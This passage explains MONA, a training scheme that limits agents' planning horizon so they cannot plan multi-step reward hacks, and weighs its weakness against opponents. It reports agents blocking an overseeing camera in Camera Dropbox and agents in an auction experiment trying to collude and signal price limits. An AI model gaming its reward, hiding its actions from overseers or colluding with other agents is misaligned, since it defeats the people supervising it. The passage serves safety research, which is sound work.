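A MONA agent learns to anticipate an opponent's reply only as well as its overseer does. Suppose each step in the made-up game ends before the opponent replies. If the overseer assumes the best reply when approving moves, the agent consolidates, as a minimax agent would. If the overseer assumes random replies, the agent grabs, as the averaging agent did.

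More training doesn't correct this second agent, because the loss of 8 comes after the step has ended and so never counts against Grab. An ordinary agent would learn from the same losses. The overseer could study the lost games and revise its approvals, but then the outcomes would again influence the reward, though more slowly and through the overseer's understanding of what went wrong.

The designer could instead make each step long enough to include the reply, or let the agent optimise over several steps. The horizon then has to be long enough to cover the opponent's punishment but too short for the agent to plan a hack. In a version of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could use longer horizons safely. But in practice, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes. A slightly longer horizon can also do worse. In an example from Farquhar and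 colleagues, an agent that optimises over one step earns 91 in total, while one that optimises over two steps earns −91.

None of the three main environments used by Farquhar and colleagues contains an opponent, and neither does Heath's extension. Farquhar's team also tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private price limit and earned the difference between that limit and what it paid. The MONA agents learned from one auction at a time, so their training included the other agent's replies within each auction. They raised their bids gradually to their limits, as the researchers had predicted.

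The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude by taking turns to win at a tiny price. The agents tried this, and some signalled their limits through the size of their opening bids, but they always went back to competing. The researchers called the result inconclusive and blamed the training setup. Even a conclusive result would have shown only whether a short horizon prevents collusion. To find out whether it leaves an agent open to counterplay, someone would have to train an opponent against a finished MONA agent and check whether the opponent wins through replies that the overseer failed to foresee.
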